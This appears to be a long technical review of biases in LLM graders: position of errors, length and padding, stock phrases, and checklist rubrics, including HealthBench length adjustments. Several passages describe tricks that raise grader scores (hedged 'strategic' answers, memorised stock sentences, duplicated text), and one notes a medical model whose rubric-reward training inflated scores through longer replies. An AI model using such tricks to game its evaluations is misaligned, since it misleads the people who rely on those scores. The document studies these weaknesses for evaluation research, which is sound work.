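| Fin-R1 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

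He and colleagues conclude that errors in the middle are the hardest to find. Six of the nine models did worst on the middle, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did best there, and GPT-4o mini found nothing in either of the first two parts. Slightly more models, seven of the nine, did best on the end. The table is also hard to reconcile with the main results, because all three of Qwen3-14B's figures are far below its overall F1 score of 43%. F1 combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of its reports that are right. The figures are probably safe to compare only within a row.

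A bigger problem is that nobody tested the same errors at different positions in these documents. Some types of error were much harder than others. Qwen3-14B's F1 was 51% on errors that need only general knowledge and 29% on those that need financial reasoning. If more of the hard errors happened to fall in the middle, even a model that ignored position would score lower there. Huang and colleagues' controlled insertions are therefore better evidence about placement, although they cover only two models.

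Most of the models in both studies are old or small by late 2026 standards, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current graders. Long documents are hard for people too. Two second-year finance students averaged an F1 of 64% on a sample of 100 of the financial documents, while GPT-4o, the best model, scored 48% on the full set.

### Missing an error or giving it less weight

A grader may deduct fewer marks for an error in the middle of an answer either because it misses the error or because it detects the error but penalizes it less. The mark alone doesn't show which happened, but one way to find out is to have the grader also list the errors it finds. Here are two invented graders that each mark 100 answers twice, once with the error first and once with it in the middle. Neither deducts anything for an error it doesn't list.

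| | Error first | Error in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader 1:** answers where it lists the error | 90 | 45 |
| Deduction when listed | 2 points | 2 points |
| Average deduction | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |
| **Grader 2:** answers where it lists the error | 90 | 90 |
| Deduction when listed | 2 points | 1 point |
| Average deduction | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |

The average marks are identical, but Grader 1 misses half of the errors it would have caught at the beginning of an answer, while Grader 2 detects them and rates them as less serious.

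A list of errors isn't a perfect record of what influenced the mark, and asking for one may change how the grader works. The tester also has to count false alarms, because a grader that flags everything as an error will catch every real one. In the financial documents, GPT-4o found 79% of the errors that needed only general knowledge, but only 39% of the errors it flagged in that category were real. In one case, it flagged "2025" as an impossible date in a sentence about a company's report for the first quarter of that year.

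The financial benchmark comes closest to measuring which errors a model detects, since the model has to quote the faulty sentence, though it gets no credit if it quotes the right sentence but names the wrong type of error. The results of Huang and colleagues are harder to interpret, because a grader can detect the error and still not prefer the copy without it. In their main benchmark, which uses answers without planted errors, GPT-4o picked the best answer 61% of the time when it compared the candidates together, but only 41% of the time when it scored each one separately. Models often gave two answers the same score, and a tie with the best answer counted as a failure. A grader using a coarse scale might similarly detect a small error and still give both copies an 8.

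The similarity ratings are better explained by models giving early statements more weight than by models overlooking late ones. With GPT-4o and Gemma, early alterations lowered the ratings more than late ones even in passages of five sentences or fewer, where a model comparing both versions is unlikely to miss a "not". Aksoy and colleagues therefore suspect a different cause from the one behind "lost in the middle". Both studies tested GPT-4o, though in different versions. It penalised early alterations most in short passages and caught errors least often in the middle of long answers, so a tester can't assume that one pattern will hold at every length.

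### A correct answer followed by a contradiction

If a grader gave the beginning of an answer too much weight, a student could put a correct statement first and contradict it later without losing marks. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tried this and two other tricks on answer matching, where the grader compares each answer with a correct reference. They used about 3,600 questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and the much harder GPQA Diamond, and removed the ones that made no sense without the options. Two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, each wrote four kinds of answer:

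| Answer | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Three or four concise sentences |
| Verbose | 10 to 15 sentences |
| Forward | The most correct option near the beginning and the most incorrect near the end, presented as equally right |
| Strategic | A vague but confident reply that includes several answers if the model is unsure |

The prompts illustrated the last two with a reply that first names Madrid as the capital of Spain and then presents Barcelona as if it were an equally correct answer.

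The two models that had written the answers graded them at temperature 0, as did Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B. Each model graded every answer once with a *binary* prompt, which allowed only 0 or 1, and once with a *continuous* prompt, which also allowed every tenth of a point in between. Khatore and colleagues report that the baseline averaged higher than the vague and verbose answers in every experiment except those in which Gemma graded GPQA answers. They had expected the baseline to score lower. Verbose answers often scored lower than concise ones, so length alone didn't raise these graders' scores.

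Gemma's results are weak evidence of how well the tricks work. Gemma gave far higher marks than the other graders on GPQA, and its average on some sets of answers was a perfect 1.0, so no trick could raise it.

The detailed figures for strategic answers on GPQA are less reassuring than the summary, and they don't support the claim that the baseline almost always won. Of the 32 effects, one for each combination of grader, writer, scoring method and type of question, 12 are positive. Seven of the 12 come from the eight combinations that used Qwen2.5-7B's answers and continuous scoring. These effects are small, with Cohen's *d* between 0.06 and 0.22, and with about 100 questions they could easily be due to chance.

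Khatore and colleagues also conclude that binary scoring resists manipulation better than continuous scoring. They counted an attack as successful if the manipulated answer scored higher than the baseline answer to the same question. On GPQA, strategic answers succeeded at most 9% of the time with binary scoring, and between 13% and 49% of the time with continuous scoring. Part of this difference follows from the definition of success, because a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 counts on the continuous scale, while a binary score can only rise from wrong to right.

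The success rate also leaves out scores that fall. When GPT-4.1 mini graded Qwen's strategic answers to quantitative questions on the continuous scale, 49% of the scores rose, but the average effect was only +0.06. The falls must have almost cancelled out the rises, so most of those "successes" may be little more than the normal variation between two answers to the same question. Binary marks are stricter and probably harder to raise, but these success rates overstate their advantage.

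The more basic problem is that the models wrote a new answer for each prompt. A verbose answer may have contained different facts, extra reasoning or new mistakes, rather than just a padded version of the concise answer. The strategic prompt also told the model that it did not need to be accurate. Lower scores for these answers may therefore be correct. Forward answers should also score badly, because an answer that presents both Madrid and Barcelona as correct doesn't match a reference answer of Madrid.

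The study suggests that these tricks are a poor way to raise marks when the grader has a reference answer. It can't show whether the graders gave more weight to the beginning, because no answer put the wrong option first and the correct one last. A tester could check this by writing the two conflicting statements once, putting them in both orders and keeping the rest of the answer the same. Both versions should get zero under a rubric that rejects contradictory answers, so a grader that accepts only the version with the correct statement first is giving too much weight to the beginning.

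## Testing length when two answers are compared

A grader that picks the longer answer 70% of the time may be grading correctly, since longer answers are often better. To judge whether 70% is too often, the tester needs to know how often the longer answer was better.

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which people have identified the better answer. The set includes both ordinary pairs and adversarial ones, in which the worse answer has a superficial appeal.

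| Part of LLMBar | Longer answer was better | GPT-4o mini chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural (ordinary pairs) | 56% | 55% |
| Neighbor (adversarial pairs) | 13% | 40% |

GPT-4o mini chose the longer answer almost exactly as often as it should have on the ordinary pairs, but three times as often as it should have on the adversarial pairs. The last column alone wrongly suggests a slight preference for long answers on the ordinary pairs and for short ones on the adversarial pairs.

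Collecting more verdicts doesn't solve the problem. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove this for a standard model of pairwise verdicts, the Bradley–Terry model, with a term for length added. Leaving out order effects, it is:

log-odds that X beats Y = (*q*X − *q*Y) + *c* × (*x*X − *x*Y)

Here *q* is an answer's quality, *x* is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and *c* is the grader's preference for length. A long answer's total is 4 whether its quality is 3 and *c* is 1, or its quality is 4 and *c* is 0. Raising the quality of every long answer by 1 and lowering *c* by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged, so we cannot distinguish a good long answer from an average one with a bonus for length, however many verdicts we collect.

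Comparing the same content at two lengths isolates *c*, because the quality is equal on both sides and cancels. Xu, Zeng and colleagues collected verdicts on such pairs from four open-weight graders. An analysis that ignored which answers shared their content gave no information about *c*, even after a 26-fold increase in the number of comparisons, but one that took the pairing into account gave a clear estimate from the same verdicts.

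### An answer against its own expansion

In the simplest controlled test, the tester lengthens an answer without adding anything of value and asks the grader which version is better. The grader should declare a tie. But a grader that calls everything a tie would pass this test, so the tester also needs pairs in which the longer answer is better. The tester can easily make these by cutting the end off a complete answer.

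| What the grader rewards | Original against expansion | Complete answer against truncated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | Tie | Complete answer wins |
| Length | Expansion wins | Complete answer wins |
| Brevity | Original wins | Truncated copy wins |
| Nothing in particular | Ties or random choices | Ties or random choices |

The truncated copies can't separate the first two rows. They are there to catch the graders in the last two.

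Soumik (2026) ran both tests in *Judging the Judges*, which has the same name as Shi and colleagues' study of answer order. The 50 expansion pairs covered mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both versions. The shorter versions averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178, about 2.8 times as many. For the 25 truncation pairs, Soumik took complete answers averaging 485 words and cut them at a sentence boundary, leaving 182 words on average.

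Five graders could choose A, B or a tie. Their length preference is the share of expansion pairs won by the longer text minus the share won by the shorter one, so +1 means the longer text always won. Soumik tried three prompts. The first was brief, the second required step-by-step analysis before the verdict, and the third added a rubric to this analysis. With the third prompt, Soumik also ran each pair in both orders.

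| Grader | Length preference, brief prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Analysis, rubric and both orders | Chose the complete answer, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 22 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 24 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 25 of 25 |

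(One passage of the paper still says that all five graders preferred shorter answers. It dates from an earlier calculation that went by the answers' positions instead of their actual lengths. These are the corrected values.)

With the brief prompt, Llama chose the longer text in 22 more pairs than the shorter one, while Claude chose the shorter text in 6 more pairs and GPT-4o in 2 more. If there were no ties, the 95% margin of error would be 0.25 to 0.28 either way, and only the preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro would be clearly different from zero. Ties would make the estimates more precise. A value near zero is also ambiguous, because GPT-4o could have correctly called nearly every pair a tie or picked the longer text about half the time.

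Soumik concludes that Claude and GPT-4o respond to quality while the other three graders favour length. For GPT-4o, this depends on the prompt. Asking it to analyse the answers step by step moved its preference for longer answers from −0.04 to +0.26, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's with the brief prompt. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may lead graders to judge the longer answer more thorough. The rubric could encourage this because it includes completeness and depth of reasoning, but GPT-4o's preference rose almost as much without the rubric.

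In the truncation test, the complete answer was always answer A, so a grader that always chose A would have scored 25 out of 25. This probably didn't matter, because the same graders showed almost no overall preference for either position when the two answers were identical. A tester should still randomise the order, which is easy to do.

### Whether the expansions were padding

The expansions were supposed to add detail but no new facts. Added detail can still be useful. Spelling out a skipped step in a mathematics answer may make it easier to follow without adding a fact, and lengthening a short story changes the story. Soumik had people judge some of the pairs used to test formatting, but none of the expansions. Checking those too would probably have been worthwhile, since Chen and colleagues discarded all of their own length edits.

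A second problem is that in 16 of the 50 pairs, the text Gemini wrote as an expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted the original as the longer text. A grader that chose the longer text here was therefore choosing the original over a condensed version, which may have lost something.

Llama's +0.44 could therefore partly reflect justified choices. But all five graders compared the same pairs, so their differing preferences can't all have been right. Llama overrated the longer texts unless they were usually better, in which case Claude underrated them.

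Xu, Zeng and colleagues controlled content more tightly by building answers to factual questions from a fixed number of true and false statements, so they knew the quality of each answer. They added clauses that sounded authoritative but had no content to some answers. When two answers were equally good, GPT-4o mini chose the elaborated one every time, but it preferred the shorter answer when the extra text was obvious filler. A test with only one kind of padding could therefore have found either a strong preference for longer answers or a preference for shorter ones.

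They also estimated *c* for 15 graders, using the elaborated answers. It was +1.78 for Llama 3.1 8B and +0.98 for GPT-4o mini, but only +0.22 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.14 for GPT-5.1 and +0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was −0.50. If order has no effect, a *c* of 1.78 means that the more elaborated of two equally good answers wins about 86% of the time, while a *c* of 0.14 means it wins about 53% of the time. These estimates assume that elaboration was unrelated to quality, which the design made roughly true. They are more useful for comparing graders than as exact values, and those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each come from a single set of 30 answers.

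### Near-zero correlations on ordinary answers

By contrast, Norman and colleagues seem to have found little relationship between length and verdict. For each of their 21 graders, they calculated the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between answers A and B, using ordinary MT-Bench pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the verdict followed length perfectly. The highest was 0.0103, for GPT-4o mini, and 18 of the 21 were below 0.005.

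All five of Soumik's graders were among the 21:

| Grader | Length preference on expansion pairs | Length correlation on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two columns measure different things, so they don't have to agree. A near-zero correlation means that, on these pairs and with this prompt, the grader did not tend to favour the longer answer more often when the difference in length was larger. It doesn't show what would happen if someone padded one of the answers. The correlation can be near zero despite a preference for length if the longer answers in the set are often worse, as they are in the adversarial part of LLMBar. It could also be near zero if the grader rewards elaboration and penalises filler, because the two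 effects would offset each other.

The correlations are so small that they raise doubt about the calculation. Even if length had no relation to the verdict, chance would typically move a correlation based on 2,391 pairs about 0.02 away from zero. The correlations for all 21 graders were within about 0.01 of zero. This could be luck, because the graders judged the same pairs and so would have similar chance errors. But some relation with length would be unsurprising on MT-Bench. Chen and colleagues could predict two-thirds of the human votes there from the surface form of the answers, and these graders agreed with 79% to 85% of the human votes that weren't ties.

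One possible explanation is how the two orders were combined. Suppose a grader always chooses the longer answer. If the calculation reverses the verdict when the answers swap places but not the difference in length, the preference counts as positive in one order and negative in the other, and cancels out. The paper's definition doesn't include how the orders were combined, so this is only a guess.

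Norman and colleagues recommend that people validating a grader with a standard pairwise prompt stop emphasizing length. They warn that they tried only one prompt and that suppressing the models' reasoning may have affected the results. The recommendation looks premature, given how the same five graders behaved on Soumik's pairs.

Another way to use ordinary answers is to treat human choices as the measure of quality. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) did this with pairs of long answers to questions that need an explanation. When a grader disagreed with people, the study counted which answer each had chosen.

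| Grader | People chose the shorter answer, grader the longer | People chose the longer answer, grader the shorter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 248 | 171 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 248 | 184 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 232 | 199 |

All three graders erred more often towards the longer answer, and for GPT-4o and Gemini the imbalance is too large to put down to chance. But the imbalance alone doesn't show a preference for length, because it also depends on how often people chose the shorter answer. If they had chosen it in 60% of all the pairs, a grader that made mistakes at random would make about 60% of them by choosing the longer answer. That would be 251 of GPT-4o's 419 mistakes, almost exactly the number observed. To rule this out, a tester should report separate error rates for pairs where people chose the shorter answer and pairs where they chose the longer one. The human choices are also a rough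 standard, since about 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer is the one that readers scored higher.

### Newer graders that punish padding

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five graders from 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tested GPT-4o and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same material.

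The test used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers. One answer was clearer and more coherent, so graders should prefer it. GPT-4 Turbo padded the worse answer in one version of the test and the better answer in another. The graders' prompt included an instruction to ignore length.

Whether a test reveals a grader's length bias can depend on which answer is padded. If a grader penalizes padding, padding the worse answer pushes it further toward the correct choice, so the verdict stays the same and the grader appears unaffected by length. The bias can cause a wrong verdict only when the better answer is padded. The reverse is true for a grader that favors padding. CALM, the earlier benchmark that supplied the answers, had padded only the worse ones.

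When the better answer was padded, all five 2026 graders switched their verdicts away from it often enough for Lukassen and colleagues to call them biased. That required the whole 95% confidence interval for the share of switched verdicts to be above 5 in 100, after subtracting the share that changed on a plain re-run. Noise can't explain much of the result, because these graders repeated 97% to nearly 100% of their verdicts on this set of questions. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding on the same material, so the effect was in the opposite direction.

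Some of the new graders' changed verdicts may have been correct. The better answer was better only because it was clearer and more coherent, and padding can make an answer less clear. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 Turbo's rewrites may have changed more than the intended feature, and they didn't have people judge the padded answers again.

They also tested eight cheaper models that give a probability for each answer without writing an explanation. Only three of these were biased against padding on the better answer. This may be because writing an explanation gives a grader the chance to criticize wordiness, but these models were also trained differently from the others, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

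These results don't directly contradict Soumik's, because Gemini elaborated on short answers of around 64 words, while GPT-4 Turbo padded answers that were already complete. The newest graders might still favour the kind of elaboration that GPT-4o mini favoured.

### Two possible causes

One common explanation is that models learn to favor longer answers from people's choices. Developers train models on large sets of comparisons in which someone has chosen the better of two answers. People choose the longer answer slightly more often, as Du and colleagues found for spoken replies, so a model could learn that length is a sign of quality. A direct test would train two copies of a model on comparisons that differed only in how often the longer answer won.

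In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) assumed that graders' biases come from training data and tried to counteract them by adding more. They trained Llama 3 8B as a grader on 268,000 preference judgements, then trained another copy on the same data plus 8,504 counter-examples. In each counter-example, the bad answer contained a serious error but had a style that graders tend to like. The second copy was more accurate on every part of LLMBar.

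This shows that training data can weaken a model's preference for attractive but wrong answers, but not that human choices created that preference. The counter-examples also dealt with style in general, not length in particular. Another of the paper's results fits the explanation poorly. Training on the ordinary preference judgements alone raised Llama's average accuracy on the adversarial parts of LLMBar from 44.8% to 63.7%. If such data mainly taught models to favour superficial features, accuracy should have fallen. However, the training also gave the model practice at grading, which could have outweighed any bias it picked up.

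Park and colleagues also gave an early estimate of when length begins to matter. They grouped LLMBar pairs by the ratio of the two answers' lengths and found that the grader trained on ordinary data became noticeably less accurate once the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one. This ratio is not a safe limit for current graders, because it comes from one small model and the pairs in each group may have differed in difficulty as well as length.

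The other explanation is that graders reward information, and longer answers usually contain more of it. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested separately how an answer's "information mass" and its "desirability" affected how graders such as GPT-4 and Qwen1.5-72B judged its quality. One of their prompts asked for a verbose reply "filled with trivial information" that strayed from the topic, and another asked for a reply that dealt closely with the question. These replies differ in relevance as well as in the amount of information, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of information.

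In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied graders that compare two answers to a question about an image. They had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer was more informative. They then measured how often each grader agreed with people, separately for cases where people preferred the more informative answer and cases where people preferred the less informative one. As a grader, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time in the first case and 26.3% in the second, a gap of 59 points. The same calculation for longer and shorter answers gave a gap of 32.9 points.

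They then kept only pairs whose answers were nearly equal in length, and the gap for informativeness shrank but remained large:

| Grader | All pairs | Pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 60.2 | 36.7 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that a preference for informative answers is the root cause of the preference for length. Their results show that these graders favour apparently informative answers even when length gives no clue, but not that the graders would ignore length if the information were equal. GPT-4o mini didn't ignore length when Xu, Zeng and colleagues added clauses with no content, although its preference against obvious filler suggests that it was responding to the appearance of information, not the number of words.

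A tester could separate the effect of length from the effect of information by varying both. For the mitochondria question, one pair of answers might give only the fact about ATP, once in 20 words and once in 40. A second pair might give the facts about ATP and membranes, again in 20 words and in 40. A grader that rewards only information should call each pair a tie. If length also affects its choice, it should favor the shorter or the longer answer.

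## Testing length when one answer gets a mark

When a grader marks one answer at a time, it has no shorter version to compare with a padded one, so unnecessary words could be harder to spot. But a padded answer also can't win just by looking fuller than another answer.

### Kinds of added text

The result can depend heavily on what the tester adds. Here are five possible additions to the mitochondria answer:

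| Added text | Example | Should it change the mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | The whole answer again | No, unless the rubric covers concision |
| Restating the question | "This question asks what mitochondria do." | No |
| Stock phrase | "Mitochondria play a vital role in living things." | Rarely, because it says almost nothing |
| Off-topic sentence | "The French Revolution began in 1789." | Only if the rubric covers relevance |
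| Fuller explanation | "Cells break down ATP when they need energy, for example to contract a muscle." | Only if the rubric rewards explanation |

Exact repetition gives the clearest result but is the least realistic of the five, because few students would repeat a whole paragraph in an answer. Fuller explanation, as in the longer essays in RAND's Judge Reliability Harness, is more realistic but may deserve a higher mark.

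### Four additions to the same 545 answers

Walsh and Ivan tested four additions separately on their system for marking answers to workplace-style dilemmas. They added text to the end of 545 answers from 318 students and had the system score each answer again from 1 to 5. The effect size *d* is the change in the average score divided by the spread of the scores.

| Text added | Average words | Average score | *d* (95% interval) |
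|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | – |
| A copy of the whole answer | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 (−0.33 to −0.16) |
| A sentence naming the skill under test | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.07) |
| A restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.09) |
| A stock sentence | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.24) |

One of the four kinds of padding lowered scores by 0.29, and another raised them by 0.17. A tester who had mixed all four in equal parts would have found an average shift of −0.03 and probably concluded that padding made no difference.

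Length itself explains very little here. Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer but left the average almost unchanged, while the stock sentence added only 12 words and had a clear effect. This may be partly because the system's formula uses only the features that the language model finds, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, so added text can affect the score only if it changes which features the model finds.

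The stock sentence was "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner." Students often memorise phrases like this for such tests. Some of the extra credit may be fair, because respect is relevant to teamwork, but a student can write the same sentence about any scenario without thinking about it. The standard deviation of the scores also fell, from 1.17 to 1.02, whereas an equal bonus for every answer would have left it unchanged. Weak answers probably gained most, because strong answers already showed respect for others or had little room to rise. Random variation between runs would also narrow the spread, since Walsh and Ivan had selected the answers by their original scores, but the other three additions reduced the standard deviation only to between 1.12 and 1.15.

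The effect of duplicating an answer is harder to judge. Walsh and Ivan treat the lower score as a good sign and suggest that the repetition made the answers less clear. But they had classed structure and organisation as irrelevant to this test, and a duplicated answer contains the same evidence of teamwork as the original. By that standard the score should not have changed, and the shift of −0.29 is an error, although students could not exploit it. The drop is easier to defend on questions about interpersonal skills, because the test's definition of those skills includes communicating clearly.

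The sample covers the whole range of scores, so the spread is wide and the effect sizes may look smaller than they would in an ordinary class. If a typical group of students had a standard deviation of 0.8, a drop of 0.29 would give a *d* of −0.36.

Both authors work for Acuity Insights, the company that built the system and runs the test. They did publish the one weakness they found, and they recommend testing more stock phrases, alone and in combination. Their results cover one system, built on GPT-5 models, and one test. A grader that assigns the mark directly, without a separate formula, could respond differently.

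### Repetition in older essay scorers

Repeating text used to raise scores much more. A second copy of a paragraph could raise the score from the early e-rater, presumably because the program counted the same features again. Phrases such as "on the other hand" and "in the final analysis" also had an outsized influence on the score.

Newer scorers based on neural networks did not necessarily solve the problem. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested a scorer built on DeBERTa, a language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. Developers train such a scorer on essays that people have already marked, so it needs no prompt or written rubric. Ravindran and Choi found it "highly susceptible" to duplicated text. According to Walsh and Ivan, duplication raised its scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6, nearly a fifth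 of the range.

One plausible reason is that better essays tend to be longer and hardly any real student repeats an entire essay. A model trained on real essays could then learn to reward length without any training example in which the extra length added nothing. A prompted language model has been trained on a far wider range of text and can follow an instruction to look for evidence of collaboration.

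The difference between +0.93 and −0.29 may not be due to newer models, though. The two systems marked different kinds of writing for different purposes, and only Acuity's has a regression formula. Running both on the same essays, with the same duplicated copies, would give a fairer comparison.

### Rewarding padding and failing to penalise it

If a padded copy of an answer scores higher than the original, the grader is rewarding padding. That is an error under almost any rubric, because the padding adds nothing that deserves marks. If the score stays the same, the grader has only failed to penalise the padding, which is an error only if the rubric gives a reason to take marks away.

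Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness* (2026), measured how far scores fell when they damaged answers to two benchmarks, HealthBench and WildBench, by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences at random, or adding irrelevant text. Scores fell sharply as more sentences were negated, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had a weaker effect, and often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter.

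These figures are in different units, so the size of the contrast is uncertain. If the slope is the fall in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of negated sentences goes from none to all, and an undamaged answer scores 0.5, then a fall of a quarter is 0.125 points. On HealthBench this would require negating about 33% of the sentences (0.125 / 0.38), which is close to the 35% for irrelevant text. With a lower starting score, the gap would be wider. Either way, the scores eventually fell, so the experiment provides no evidence that off-topic text earned marks.

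Sharma and colleagues overgeneralize when they argue, in a summary of *RubricRobustness* for general readers, that a trustworthy grader should lower its score whenever someone damages an answer. If a biology quiz gives one mark for energy and one for ATP, the score should stay the same when someone deletes a sentence about membranes or adds one about the French Revolution.

A rubric should penalise irrelevant text when it makes the answer worse for its purpose. For example, a reply to a patient with chest pain is worse if six paragraphs about diet come before the advice to call an ambulance. Penalties also make sense when an exam tests whether students can select what matters, or when a student lists every possibility in the hope that one is correct. For a quiz on facts, setting a word limit is simpler than having the grader decide how many marks to deduct for each irrelevant remark.

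To find out whether a missing penalty is due to the rubric or the model, the tester can add an explicit criterion, such as "loses two points if more than a quarter of the reply is off topic", and grade the same answers again. If the scores now fall, the original rubric had a gap. If they don't, the model isn't applying the criterion. Sharma and colleagues likewise present their method as a way to check how much a rubric covers.

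In an extreme case, Walsh and Ivan paired whole answers with questions about a different skill. The share with the lowest possible score rose from 3.7% to 35.0%, so nearly two-thirds of the mismatched answers still scored above the minimum. They suggest flagging such answers separately so that a person can decide what to do with them.

False additions can also escape a penalty. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compared the rubric scores of original medical answers with those of copies to which three language models had added false statements. On HealthBench, where questions had between 2 and 31 criteria, the two versions tied less often on questions with more criteria (*r* = −0.31). But when their scores differed, the original was also less likely to win on those questions (*r* = −0.22). Extra criteria seem to have produced more score differences without making those differences much more reliable.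 A false statement doesn't lower the score if no criterion covers it, and checklist writers can't foresee every mistake.

### Why a checklist can favour a long answer

A checklist rubric divides the mark among many criteria. In HealthBench, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, and the marker records whether the reply met it. The score depends on the total points. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that newer rubric systems, including ones that generate or select criteria automatically, still mostly use such a weighted sum.

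For example, a patient might ask about a new headache, and the replies might be graded on ten criteria worth one point each. A 100-word reply covers the most likely cause and the warning signs, and meets four criteria. A 400-word reply covers the same points and adds remarks about sleep, caffeine, eyesight, screens and painkillers. Two of those remarks happen to match criteria, so it scores six. A perfectly accurate human marker would give the same scores, so the longer reply's advantage comes from the rubric, not from a bias in the grading model.

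Criteria with negative points are a partial safeguard. The average gain from one more remark is:

(chance of meeting a criterion × points gained) − (chance of a penalty × points lost)

If a remark has a 10% chance of earning 5 points and a 2% chance of losing 8, it raises the expected score by 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34 points. Adding remarks keeps raising the expected score until the writer runs out of ones that might be on the list, or until the risk of saying something harmful grows.

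Repeating a sentence can't meet a new criterion, so a checklist grader may pass the repetition test perfectly and still give higher scores to models that ramble. The tester also needs to add true but marginal remarks, the kind a model might include in case they count, and see which of the grader's verdicts on individual criteria change from "not met" to "met". If the new text has nothing to do with the criterion, the grader made a mistake. If the new text does meet it, the grader was right, and the people who wrote the rubric have to decide whether that remark was worth a point.

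Answer matching usually lacks this incentive because there is only one answer to match. This may partly explain why verbose answers often scored lower than concise ones in Khatore and colleagues' experiments.

### Health benchmarks that adjust for length

OpenAI, which created HealthBench, now reports scores with a correction for length. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the reason described above, that longer replies have more chances to meet positive criteria. To set the correction, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and measured how the score changed with length. On HealthBench, the correction subtracts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters (roughly 80 words) above 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for replies below 2,000.

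OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published earlier in 2026, gives both versions of the HealthBench score for five models:

| Model | Average length, in characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |

Ranking the five models by unadjusted score gives the same order as ranking them by reply length. If length and score were unrelated, this would happen once in 120 times. Adjusting for length moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last. The much newer GPT-6 Astra scores 56.9 before the adjustment, seven points below GPT-5.1, with replies less than half as long. After the adjustment, it leads GPT-5.1 by 58.3 to 50.9.

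The correction doesn't separate padding from useful content. A model told to write more will usually add both, so the 2.99 points include marks that the extra text deserved. The effect also depends on the set of questions. OpenAI's penalty is 3.92 points per 500 characters on HealthBench Hard but 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, where all these models score around 95 and have little left to gain.

Length matters even more once developers train models on checklist scores. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, describes a medical model trained partly on rewards from a grader with a rubric for each conversation. The model had the best HealthBench Hard score of those compared without a length adjustment, but fell behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 when the scores were adjusted for length.

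| Model, with reasoning off | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B, from which NAVER built KMed | 22.95 | 18.50 |

Training raised the unadjusted score by 18.9 points but the adjusted score by only 6.8, so the adjustment removes nearly two-thirds of the apparent improvement. Judging from the adjustments, the average reply grew from about 2,600 to 4,100 characters. The rubric rewards may not be the only cause of the longer replies, because NAVER also trained the model on 50,000 sample replies written by another model. NAVER set no explicit length limit during training and lists concision as something to improve.

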